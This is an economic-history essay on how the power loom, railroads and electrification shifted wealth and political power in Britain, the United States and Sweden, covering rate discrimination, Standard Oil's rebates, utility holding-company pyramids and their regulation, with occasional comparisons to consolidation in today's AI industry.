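The weavers had few other jobs to move into. Cotton factories grew too slowly before the 1820s to absorb many of them, and the power-loom factories often hired women and children, who could be paid less. No other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived. Some also preferred poverty at home to factory discipline. The displaced spinners had been luckier, because weaving, the next step in making cloth, was still done by hand. When the power loom arrived, machines already did most of the spinning. Automating one step of office work with AI could likewise raise demand for people who do the next step, until AI can do that too.

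Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during these years. He had believed that when a machine displaced workers, the capital that had paid their wages would still be available to hire them to make something else. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief, where he must have heard a great deal about low wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think this experience influenced him, although no one has found a particular moment when he changed his mind.

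Ricardo explains his mistake in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay workers the following year. He still has £20,000 of capital and the same profit, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

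Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, calls this "capital-biased technological change", meaning change that raises demand for capital and reduces demand for labor. Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He thought that capitalists would save more as goods became cheaper, and that their savings would in time restore demand for labor, much as in Allen's model. He also warned that if a country discouraged machinery, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He admitted that the machine in his example arrived suddenly only to keep the example simple, and that real inventions spread gradually.

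### Who held the largest fortunes

Most of the richest people in Britain were probably not factory owners. On Crafts's figures, profits grew from 17 to 31 percent of national income between 1770 and 1860, while land rents shrank from 22 to 9 percent, which he describes as a shift from the old rich to the new rich. But "profits" here include the earnings of small businesses, rent from houses and, later, income from railways, so their growth is weak evidence about the very richest people. The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied landownership records and the estates that wealthy people left at death, and found that great landowners held most of the largest fortunes until late in the nineteenth century. Among other rich people, bankers and merchants, especially in London, were more prominent than manufacturers.

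Landowners' wealth did not guarantee them control of the state. They still dominated Parliament in the 1840s, and most strongly opposed repealing the Corn Laws. They lost to a campaign led by the manufacturer Richard Cobden and to a prime minister, Robert Peel, who split his own party over repeal. Irwin and Chepeliev estimate that repeal cost landowners 3 to 4 percent of their income. Manufacturers seem to have gained real political influence well before they overtook landowners in wealth, which is a reason not to judge who holds political power by lists of the richest people.

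### Which reforms came before wages rose

The British dates give only partial support to the institutions view, since several of the main reforms came after pay had begun to rise.

| Reform | Date | Timing relative to the rise in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Combination Acts, which had banned workers from organizing for better pay | 1824, partly reversed in 1825 | About a decade before |
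| First Factory Act with government inspectors | 1833 | Just before |
| Repeal of the Corn Laws | 1846 | About a decade after the rise began |
| Secure legal status for unions | 1871 | More than thirty years after |
| End of criminal penalties for workers who broke their contracts | 1875 | About forty years after |

The repeal of the Combination Acts came at the right time to be a cause, but it didn't help the workers who had complained most loudly. Handloom weavers' pay was still falling in 1830. In the cotton factories, where workers were easier to organize, real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850. Workers who tried to bargain also still faced the Master and Servant laws, which made it a crime to leave a job before the contract ended.

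The Factory Acts changed conditions more than pay. The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older children, and an act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. The acts greatly improved the lives of the people they covered and may have raised their hourly pay, which figures for weekly earnings would miss. But textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 percent of British workers in 1851, so rules for textile mills cannot explain a rise in wages across the economy.

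Repeal of the Corn Laws came too late to start the rise in wages, and its effect was probably too small to sustain it. The consumption wage grew by about 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, many times the effect that Irwin and Chepeliev attribute to repeal. Allen doubts that cheap food was decisive later either, since his model roughly reproduces late nineteenth-century wage growth without including the large imports of American grain that reached Britain after 1870.

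The timing of the rise in wages fits the new kinds of work that Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize, such as running railways, repairing machines and keeping accounts, better than it fits wider voting rights and stronger unions. Some new work appeared even during the pause. The lower middle class, which included many people in newer occupations, grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. But most working men still had no vote when wages began to rise.

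The best evidence that law affected pay comes from the end of the period. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied the criminal penalties for breaking a work contract. Prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, which suggests that employers used the courts to keep workers who could have earned more elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the penalties in 1875, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more workers, and pay everywhere responded more strongly to demand. This is close to a fair test of the institutions view, because it compares places that had the same technology but had enforced the law to different degrees. It shows that the law had been keeping some workers' pay down, but the repeal came too late to explain the rise in British wages that had begun about forty years earlier.

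## Railroads in the United States: private networks, political influence and regulation

American railroad owners had power over everyone who needed to ship something along their routes, while a British mill owner's steam engine gave him power mainly over his workers. Between the 1860s and the early 1900s, railroad owners used their position to favor some businesses over others and to win help from legislatures. Their history is probably the best evidence on whether owning a private network brings lasting political power.

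### Local monopoly and unequal rates

How much a railroad could charge depended on the shipper's alternatives. Hornbeck and Rotemberg use typical late nineteenth-century costs of 0.63 cents to carry a ton one mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. At those rates, sending a ton of grain 100 miles cost about $1.63 by rail, including $1 for loading and unloading, and $23.10 by wagon. They estimate that an average ton of traded goods was worth only about $39. A railroad could charge a farmer with no river or rival line nearby many times its usual rate before wagons became cheaper.

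Railroads did charge such customers more. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1886, the Wabash railroad had charged $39 to ship a carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and $65 for a similar carload from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. The railroad attributed the difference to greater competition for Peoria's traffic.

This is price discrimination, charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. It infuriated farmers, but a railroad with high fixed costs sometimes needed it to survive. Suppose a line costs $100,000 a year to maintain, plus $1 for each ton it carries. A lake port will send 20,000 tons by rail if the rate is no higher than the $3 that boats charge. An inland town will send 20,000 tons at any rate up to $6. If everyone pays $3, the railroad loses $20,000 a year. If everyone pays $6, the port uses boats and the railroad just breaks even. But if the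 port pays $3, the railroad can break even by charging the town only $4. So price discrimination can help even the customers who pay more, if something stops the railroad from charging them $6.

### Standard Oil's rebates

Railroads also charged competitors in the same town different prices, usually through rebates, which were secret refunds of part of the published rate. The most notorious plan involved the South Improvement Company, a group of oil refiners that included John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. In January 1872 the company signed contracts with the three main railroads that carried oil to the East Coast. The journalist Ida Tarbell later published the rates for refiners in Cleveland, who brought in crude oil from Pennsylvania and sent refined oil to New York. The table treats one barrel of crude as yielding one barrel of refined oil.

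| Freight per barrel | Refiner in the scheme | Independent refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil to Cleveland | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Refined oil to New York | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Total paid | $1.90 | $2.80 |
| Amount the railroads would pass to the South Improvement Company | $0 | $0.90 |
| Amount the railroads would keep | $1.90 | $1.90 |

The last payment, called a drawback, would have hurt competitors much more than an ordinary discount. An independent refiner would have paid 90 cents more per barrel than a member, and the members' company would have received that 90 cents. The railroads would have kept the same amount per barrel from either refiner.

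The railroads agreed to the contracts to end their price wars. The contracts gave the Pennsylvania Railroad 45 percent of the eastbound oil traffic and the other two lines 27.5 percent each, and the refiners were to keep shipments in those proportions. The economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard Oil gained its dominance largely by policing a railroad cartel in this way.

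Oil producers found out about the scheme and refused to sell to the group. Pennsylvania revoked the company's charter within months, before the railroads had paid any rebates. By then Standard Oil had bought 22 of its 26 Cleveland competitors. Historians disagree about how many sold because of the scheme, since refining was already overcrowded and many firms were losing money.

Some of Standard Oil's ordinary rebates reflected real savings. In an earlier deal, it had promised one railroad sixty carloads a day, which let the railroad run full trains straight to New York instead of collecting scattered cars. But large shippers could also get discounts just by threatening to move their business elsewhere. By about 1880, Standard Oil controlled around 90 percent of American oil refining. Its rebates and its unusual efficiency both contributed to this dominance. The rebates show how the owners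 of a network can help create a monopoly in an industry they don't own.

### How railroads turned money into political influence

The railroads to the Pacific depended on politics from the start, because they could not have been built without public money. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 offered two companies land and government bonds to build a line to California, and an act of 1864 doubled the land grant. The builders could then receive 12,800 acres per mile of track, plus $16,000 to $48,000 in bonds, depending on the terrain. Over the following decades, federal land grants to railroads totaled about 130 million acres, more than the area of California.

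*AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025) includes an interview with the historian Richard White, who wrote *Railroaded*, a critical history of these lines. In White's view, the government took the risk and guaranteed the profits of men who knew how to get subsidies and loans but knew nothing about running railroads. They used as little of their own money as they could and sold bonds backed by their equipment, track, land grants and even future profits, often receiving only $75 or $80 for a bond that promised to repay $100.

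Insiders could get rich even if their railroad went bankrupt. Their main method, according to James Kwak's review of White's book, quoted in A Farmer in Ohio's *The Transcontinental Railroads* (2011), was to have the railroad overpay a construction company they also owned. Suppose they own a tenth of the railroad and all of the construction company. If track costs $30,000 a mile to build and the railroad pays $50,000, they gain $20,000 a mile as builders and lose $2,000 as shareholders. The other shareholders, the lenders and perhaps the government bear the rest of that loss.

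Crédit Mobilier was the construction company of the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first line to California. Estimates of its profit range from about $13 million to more than $40 million. In 1867 and 1868 one of its leaders, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold shares to other members of Congress for far less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member the next year, but no one went to prison.

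Railroads usually sought influence in less dramatic ways. They gave legislators, judges and newspaper editors free passes, which were valuable to people who traveled constantly and cost the railroads almost nothing. White, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The New Gilded Age* (2015), calls the system "retail corruption". Corporations looked for "friends" among politicians already in office, offered them favors and financial tips, and paid bribes when necessary. Influencing elections was much harder. Senate elections were an exception because state legislatures chose senators until 1913, so a railroad had to win over only a few dozen legislators.

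Railroads often used this influence against each other. White's *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby* describes the fight in the 1870s between Tom Scott, who wanted a federal subsidy for a southern line to the Pacific, and Collis Huntington, who wanted to stop him. Scott never got his subsidy. Congress could also act against both sides' interests. In 1878 it forced the Pacific railroads to set aside part of their earnings to repay the government. White's remark to Thompson that railroad men had largely bought Congress seems too strong, at least for issues on which rich companies disagreed. Railroads had a better chance of getting their way when they all wanted the same thing, such as weak regulation.

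### How financial crashes led to consolidation

Railroads had to pay interest on their debts whether or not they had traffic, so a recession could ruin many of them at once. The panic of 1873 began when Jay Cooke's bank, which was financing the Northern Pacific, failed. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that more than 100 railroads went bankrupt and that a five-year depression followed. After another panic in 1893, railroads that owned about a quarter of the country's track were in bankruptcy.

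A bankrupt railroad rarely disappeared, because its track was worth little anywhere else. Suppose a company borrows $20 million at 5 percent to build a line and owes $1 million a year in interest. In a depression it earns $600,000 and defaults. A buyer who gets the line for $8 million earns 7.5 percent a year from the same traffic. People who still had cash or credit during a depression could therefore acquire a network for much less than it had cost to build.

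Kshirsagar reports in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of U.S. railroad mileage by the early 1900s. The banker J. P. Morgan combined bankrupt southern lines into the Southern Railway, Edward Harriman controlled the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific, and James J. Hill dominated the northern routes. These men built most of their combinations after 1893, although Kshirsagar dates the consolidation from the panic of 1873.

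The law gave railroads another reason to merge. In 1887 Congress banned agreements to share traffic, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads could not jointly fix rates either. Competing lines could still avoid price wars by coming under a single owner, until the court began to limit that too in 1904, when it broke up Hill and Morgan's Northern Securities Company.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He had earlier said that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

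Such a bust could happen even if AI is useful. DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, endorses the economics writer Noah Smith's warning that lenders could lose patience before the profits arrive, as they did in 1873. West (2026) testified to the Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. Morgan Stanley projected that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half that amount in cash.

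Wheeler's warning is plausible, and AI might consolidate faster than the railroads did. The railroads that built most aggressively were often the first to fail, but the companies spending the most on AI have large profits from other businesses, so a smaller developer that depends on investors would probably run out of money before Google did. This is less certain if the largest companies also borrow heavily, and Thompson reports that borrowing for AI data centers surged in autumn 2025.

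Buying a failed AI company might also be less valuable than buying a failed railroad. Track could last for decades, while Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a buyer might mainly want the AI company's staff, customers, buildings and electricity connections. A new competitor could later buy better chips, but nobody could easily assemble a second route into Manhattan. White is wary of these comparisons, and says in *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012) that "the stronger the parallels, the harder it is to write good history".

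### How far the economic gains spread

All this corruption and consolidation is compatible with railroads having greatly benefited the people who used them. The best estimates of those benefits come from Hornbeck and Rotemberg, who measure each county's "market access", meaning how cheaply it could trade with people elsewhere. For a county *o*, it is

market access of *o* = sum over all other counties *d* of (population of *d*) × (trade cost between *o* and *d*)^(−3.05)

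The trade cost is 1 plus the ratio of the freight cost per ton to $38.70, the estimated value of an average ton. If a county's only trading partner has 100,000 people and is 100 miles away by wagon, its market access is about 24,000. A railroad between them raises this to about 88,000, close to the 100,000 it would be if freight were free.

Comparing places with and without railroads would be misleading, because companies preferred to build where they expected growth. Measuring market access helps with this problem, since a new line in Ohio can change access for a county that gets no new track. Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied 1,802 counties, comparing each county's changes between 1860 and 1880 with those of other counties in the same state. Their results hardly changed when they controlled for local railroad construction. They also got similar results from a test based on waterways, which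 relied on the fact that counties with cheap water transport had less to gain from railroads.

A county whose market access grew by 24 percent more than another's had about 20 percent more growth in a measure called aggregate productivity. This measure is the revenue of the county's manufacturers minus what they spent on materials, labor and capital, so it is not the same as output per worker. Manufacturers spent about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, a workshop that doubled its sales from $100 to $200 would increase its surplus from $20 to $40 without improving its methods. Better market access raised the number of manufacturing establishments but had little effect on their average size, so at the county level it did not concentrate production in larger factories.

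Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated the national effect by modeling the American economy of 1890 without railroads. Their estimate depends heavily on how many people would have lived in the United States in that case.

| Assumed US population without railroads | Loss of aggregate productivity | Loss in workers' living standards |
|---|---|---|
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
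| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |

The 26.7 percent figure gets the most attention, but it rests on the extreme assumption that, without railroads, so many people would have stayed away or left that the remaining workers would have been no worse off. If the population had stayed the same, productivity would have fallen much less, but workers would have lost about a third of their real income. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and in all the intermediate cases American workers gained substantially from railroads.

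Railroads also benefited landowners. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that removing all railroads in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64 percent. Many farmers owned their land, so some of the people who complained most about railroads owed much of their wealth to them.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the railroads received only 7 percent of their social return in 1890, but this share also depends on the assumed population. The companies' owners and lenders received about $285 million that year, while farmland gained $414 million a year in value and aggregate productivity rose by $3.2 billion. The productivity figure comes from the 26.7 percent estimate. With the 5.5 percent estimate and the same land gains, the railroads' share would be roughly 21 percent. Neither calculation includes the profits that insiders took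 through construction companies. The railroads' share was therefore probably larger than 7 percent, but it is unlikely to have been a majority.

These estimates are less informative about unfair pricing, because the model uses the same rate per mile for every railroad. They do suggest that high rates would have done much less damage than having no railroads. Doubling rates everywhere would have lowered aggregate productivity in 1890 by 8.7 percent, about a third of the loss from removing the network.

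White could also be right that the transcontinental lines should not have been built when and where they were, even if railroads as a whole brought large gains. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, the 1890 economy would have been just 2.6 percent less productive with only the railroads of 1880. Companies laid more than 70,000 miles of track in the 1880s, more than in any other decade, and much of it therefore seems to have added little to productivity by 1890.

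### Railroads also helped governments and protesters

Railroad owners did not control all the political uses of their networks. Governments could use trains to enforce laws in remote places and to move mass armies, and protesters could use them to organize.

*Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2021) studies school inspectors in Sweden. The national government wanted every parish to open a permanent school, but many parishes preferred cheaper schools that moved from place to place. In 1861 parliament appointed inspectors, who could do little more than criticize parishes that fell short. Seven years later, about 35 percent of children in the average district attended permanent schools. Among districts more than 30 kilometers from the inspector's home, the share was about 17 percentage points higher where the inspector could travel by train.

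The inspectors' visits were probably the cause, rather than any greater wealth or modernity in districts with railroads. Having a station made little difference if the inspector's own district had none, and railroads that the government had planned but not yet built also made little difference. However, the data cover only one year. Inspectors also wanted children to learn more history and geography, but the evidence that trains helped with this is weaker.

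Swedish railroads also spread movements that challenged the government. *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation* (Melander, 2020) followed 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910 as unions, left-wing parties, temperance societies and independent churches grew to 700,000 members in a country of 5.5 million. All of them wanted more people to have the vote. To avoid confusing the effects of railroads with those of local prosperity, Melander compared municipalities by their distance from routes in early plans for the network. Those with better rail access were more likely to have a local branch of these movements, and their branches grew faster. The number of arriving passengers predicted this growth, but the amount of freight did not, which suggests that traveling activists mattered more than trade.

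Almost 150,000 women joined a wave of protests against saloons in 1873 and 1874, when women in the United States could vote only in Wyoming and Utah. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) uses railroad accidents, which temporarily cut some towns off from others, to test whether the protests spread by rail. At the movement's peak, one more protest among a town's rail-linked neighbors made the town six times as likely to hold its own within ten days. Trains carried speakers and newspapers, and protests spread best between towns that also had a telegraph.

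These studies show that a privately owned network can help people who have no share in it, but not that this help outweighed the owners' political advantages. It probably mattered that nineteenth-century railroads could not easily tell what their passengers were planning, or refuse to carry them because of it.

### Thirty-five years of attempts to regulate

Farmers and merchants turned to their state governments for help against discriminatory rates. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, named after the Grange, a farmers' organization. These laws limited what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. They extended the old legal idea of a common carrier, a business that must serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms.

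A Chicago warehouse firm challenged the Illinois law, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld it. The majority held that people who put their property to a use that affects the public must accept some public control, and that owners who thought the limits unfair should appeal to voters rather than judges. The court also upheld state limits on railroad rates in cases decided the same day. But the railroads had already started to win in the legislatures. They had blamed the laws for cuts in service and construction, although the depression was also responsible, and by 1878 Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had repealed their strictest limits.

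In 1886, the court ruled in the case about Peoria and Gilman that states could not regulate shipments that crossed state lines. This left most important rates beyond any government's control, so Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. The act required rates to be "reasonable and just", banned rebates, and made railroads publish their prices. It also banned charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line in the same direction, if conditions were similar. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

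The courts soon removed most of the commission's power. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one, so a railroad could replace an illegal rate with one only slightly lower. In another case that year, the court ruled that competition at a more distant town could justify charging less to ship there than to a nearer one, the practice that had angered places like Gilman. Railroads won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905.

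Congress strengthened the ban on rebates in 1903, with the support of many railroads, which were tired of giving discounts to powerful customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906, which most railroads fought, went further. It let the commission set maximum rates that took effect unless a court intervened, extended regulation to oil pipelines, and ended most free passes. The railroads' political and legal influence was temporary, but by then it had lasted about 35 years from the first Granger laws, which was most of a shipper's working life.

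Kshirsagar credits common-carrier rules with helping to keep railroads from capturing their customers' gains, but acknowledges that the rules took almost two decades to become effective. This delay weakens the explanation, because Hornbeck and Rotemberg's low estimate of the railroads' share is for 1890, sixteen years before the Hepburn Act. Average freight rates also fell from about 0.94 cents per ton-mile in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900, when the commission was close to powerless. Competition on the main routes and the difficulty of charging for every benefit a railroad created must have been the main limits on the railroads' share. This favors the diffusion view on the total gains, but the institutions view better explains who was treated fairly, because competition did little for a town with one railroad or an oil refiner whose rival got secret discounts.

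### Did the regulators end up serving the railroads?

Many economists and historians draw a different lesson from the commission's history. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroad leaders had wanted federal regulation all along, because it could stop the price wars they had failed to end on their own. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is now known as regulatory capture.

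The commission's later record gives this view considerable support. In 1920 Congress let it set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to trucks, which had become the railroads' main competitors. New trucking companies needed the commission's permission to enter a market, and existing carriers could object. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980, and inflation-adjusted freight rates fell substantially in the following years.

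The evidence for capture is much weaker for the commission's early decades. If railroads had designed the 1887 regulation, they would hardly have banned their own agreements to share traffic, or spent the next eighteen years fighting the commission in court. After 1906 the commission repeatedly refused to let rates rise, even as costs increased. The historian Albro Martin argued in 1971 that it was so hostile to railroads that it deprived them of investment, which would also be a serious failure, but the opposite of capture.

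The commission seems to have shifted from protecting shippers to protecting railroads as the railroads' circumstances changed. In 1906 many shippers had no good alternative to their local line, and a limit on rates protected them. By 1935 trucks could have given them an alternative, but the commission was well placed to keep trucks out. Its critics are right about the later period, but ending most rate controls in 1980 was relatively safe largely because shippers could turn to trucks, an option the farmers around Gilman had lacked.

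## Electrification: cheap motors, utility empires and public power

An electric company, like a railroad, usually owned the only line that reached its customers, but the customers owned the motors. A motor small enough to drive one lathe was cheap and nearly as efficient as a large one, while larger power stations produced electricity more cheaply than small ones. Small workshops therefore gained their own source of mechanical power in the same decades that a few groups of companies took control of most of the American electricity supply.

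### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to a History News Network article on the work of the economic historian Paul David, owners built these factories on many floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth. To use a single machine on a Sunday, a factory had to run the engine and the main shafts.

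The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines, so little changed. Engineers then tried a smaller motor for each group of machines, and finally a motor on every machine. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work and switch each one on only when they needed it. *More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, reports that in Swedish engineering workshops, shop floors became less crowded, machines no longer blocked the windows, and cranes could move heavy parts.

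This took decades. In 1900, about twenty years after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", David attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam mill costs $50,000 a year to run and an electric one $40,000, and either building costs $15,000 a year to finance. A newcomer will choose the electric mill, at $55,000 a year instead of $65,000. But an owner who has already paid for a steam mill can keep running it for $50,000 a year, which is less than the $55,000 for a new electric mill, and will wait until the old building wears out.

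American manufacturing productivity accelerated markedly only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory designed around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and raised output per worker. This is probably the diffusion view's best example of slow reorganization.

It is less clear whether electric motors did more for small factories or large ones. In Sweden around 1906, a three-horsepower motor cost about 420 kronor, less than an unskilled worker's yearly wage, and farmers and workshop owners could wheel one from task to task. A Swedish government inquiry reported in 1939 that small-scale industry had been able to start in places that previously had no opportunity for manufacturing. But large factories could benefit more from the freedom to rearrange machines, as Ford did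 with its assembly lines. The average American factory grew in the early twentieth century, so cheap motors did not shift production toward small workshops overall, though they may have kept many of them in business.

### Why Insull wanted every customer in Chicago

Samuel Insull, who had been Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago electric company in 1892 and made it one of the largest in the world. His main insight concerned the timing of demand. Electricity was expensive to store, so a company needed enough equipment for its busiest moment, and most of that equipment then stood idle for the rest of the day. Engineers measure this problem with the load factor:

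load factor = average output ÷ peak output

Suppose a 1,000-kilowatt station costs $100,000 a year to finance and staff, plus 1 cent in fuel for each kilowatt-hour. If it serves only homes that need its full output for four hours each evening, its load factor is 17 percent and each kilowatt-hour costs 7.8 cents. If it also serves a factory that needs the full output for eight hours during the day, the load factor rises to 50 percent and the cost falls to 3.3 cents. The owner can charge the factory 3 cents, far below the old average cost, and still earn more than before.

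Insull therefore offered low rates to streetcar companies and factories. Connecting neighboring towns made sense for the same reason. If one town needs 1,000 kilowatts in the evening and 600 at noon, and a mill town needs the reverse, two separate companies must build 2,000 kilowatts of capacity, but a single company with a connecting line needs only 1,600. Larger steam turbines also produced power more cheaply than small ones. Local electricity supply was therefore close to a natural monopoly, and the area that one company could serve efficiently kept growing.

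Insull publicly asked for state regulation in 1898, partly because he preferred it to competition or city ownership. Kolko's theory is that businesses wanted to be regulated, and Insull's position fits it better than most of the railroads' early history does. State commissions, which spread rapidly after 1907, protected utilities from rivals in return for control over their rates. A utility charged for each kilowatt-hour, so it could not take a share of the profits when a factory found a better use for its power. Kshirsagar contrasts this limit with the unregulated prices of AI services.

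### How a small stake could control a large group

State commissions could regulate local operating companies, but most had no authority over the holding companies that owned their shares, often from another state. Financiers stacked these holding companies into pyramids, in which one company controlled others that controlled others in turn. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) reports that companies in such groups generated almost 75 percent of American electricity by 1926, and that by 1930, 19 groups controlled 90 percent of the operating companies.

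This invented example has three levels. Each company raises half its money from bonds and non-voting shares and half from voting shares. The owner above it buys half of the voting shares, which for simplicity is enough for control.

| Level | Assets | Bonds and non-voting shares | Voting shares | Bought by the owner above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating companies | $160 million | $80 million | $80 million | $40 million |
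| Lower holding company | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Upper holding company | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The family at the top invests $2.5 million and controls $160 million of power stations and lines, 64 times as much. Every level pays 6 percent on its bonds and non-voting shares, and everything left over goes to the voting shareholders. If the operating companies earn 8 percent on their assets, the family earns 22 percent a year. But if the operating companies' earnings fall by a third, the family's income almost disappears, because each level has to make its fixed payments first. If earnings fall much further, the upper holding company can no longer pay its bondholders, even though the power stations are still making money.

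Real American groups usually held larger stakes than this. Kandel and colleagues find that in 1932 the controlling owners held around 70 percent of the common shares in the average listed company in a group. With 70 percent at every level, the family in the example would need $6.9 million, still less than a twentieth of the assets it controls.

A small-town utility that joined a pyramid could get better engineers and cheaper loans. Pyramids also offered a way around rate regulation. Commissions typically let a utility charge enough to cover its costs plus a fair profit. If a holding company sold its own utility $100,000 worth of engineering services for $150,000, the utility could try to pass the higher cost on to its customers, and the extra $50,000 would go to the holding company, which the commission did not regulate.

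The groups' owners also tried to influence their regulators directly. In 1926 Insull gave at least $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated his utilities. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

Insull's empire had been the country's third-largest utility group. It collapsed in 1932, and investors lost more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar. Kandel and colleagues add that its companies had been insuring each other against losses, so they failed together. The power stations survived, as the railroads' track had.

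### What the 1935 Act did to American business groups

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 restricted the pyramids directly. Under what opponents called the "death sentence" clause, a group could keep only utilities that formed a connected system and operated in one industry, either electricity or gas. It could have no more than two levels, a holding company and its operating companies. The act also restricted loans and dividends within groups and limited their lobbying.

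The utilities fought hard against the bill, flooding Congress with telegrams. A Senate investigation found that some carried the names of people who had never agreed to send them. After the bill passed, the companies delayed its enforcement in court until 1940, and the Supreme Court settled the last major challenge only in 1946. Even so, the utility groups lost their political fight much sooner than the railroads had. They grew fastest in the 1920s, and Congress had voted to break them up by 1935, though it took a depression and a famous bankruptcy.

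Kandel and colleagues traced the ownership of the 200 largest American corporations outside finance, together with the companies they controlled, at six dates between 1926 and 1950. They defined a business group as at least three publicly traded companies controlled by the same owner. Such groups held more than 40 percent of all corporate assets in 1940 and about 10 percent in 1950. The number of groups fell from 28 to 18, and family-controlled groups were the most likely to disappear.

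The act clearly changed the utilities. The average surviving utility group had four levels in 1940 and two, the legal maximum, in 1950. But most groups were in other industries, where the act did not apply. Of about 900 companies that left business groups between 1937 and 1950, only 149 were on the Securities and Exchange Commission's list of companies restructuring under the act.

A tax on dividends paid from one company to another probably also mattered. It began in 1935 at a low rate and reached about 14 percent by the early 1940s. Because the tax applied each time a dividend moved up a level, it was much heavier for tall pyramids:

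share of the dividend lost = 1 − (1 − tax rate)^(number of times taxed)

At a tax rate of 14 percent, a dividend that passed through three taxable levels lost 36 percent of its value. From 1942, parent companies could avoid the tax by owning at least 85 percent of a subsidiary. The average stake rose from 66 percent in 1940 to 75 percent in 1950, which is consistent with owners responding to the tax. Antitrust enforcement had little direct effect, since only 15 of the 640 cases brought in the 1940s involved companies in these groups.

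These figures probably overstate how much control became less concentrated. The tax code encouraged parents to buy all the remaining shares of their subsidiaries, which could remove a group from the count while the same people ran the same assets. The evidence also lacks a comparison with similar groups that faced no new laws, so it cannot show how many would have dissolved anyway after the Depression. Kandel and colleagues reasonably attribute the breakup of pyramids to a combination of laws over many years, backed by lasting public hostility to big business, rather than to the 1935 Act alone. The breakup does not explain much of the general fall in inequality in these decades, which had larger causes.

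### What public power changed

In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Suppose a line costs $100 a year per mile to finance and maintain. On a street with 50 houses per mile, each household can cover its share with $2 a year, but on a road with three farms per mile, each farm has to pay about $33 before paying for any electricity. Private companies therefore concentrated on towns. The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935, lent money at low interest to cooperatives that farmers owned. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity.

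Several studies find that this helped rural areas. According to Molinder and colleagues, Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found that the program raised farm productivity and made farmers less likely to look for work elsewhere. *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* (Leknes and Modalsli, 2020) cites research by Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, who found that electrified rural areas gained population and farm jobs between 1930 and 1960, and that property values there rose. Lewis also found that fewer infants died. Landowners received the gains in land values, so tenant farmers may have benefited less.

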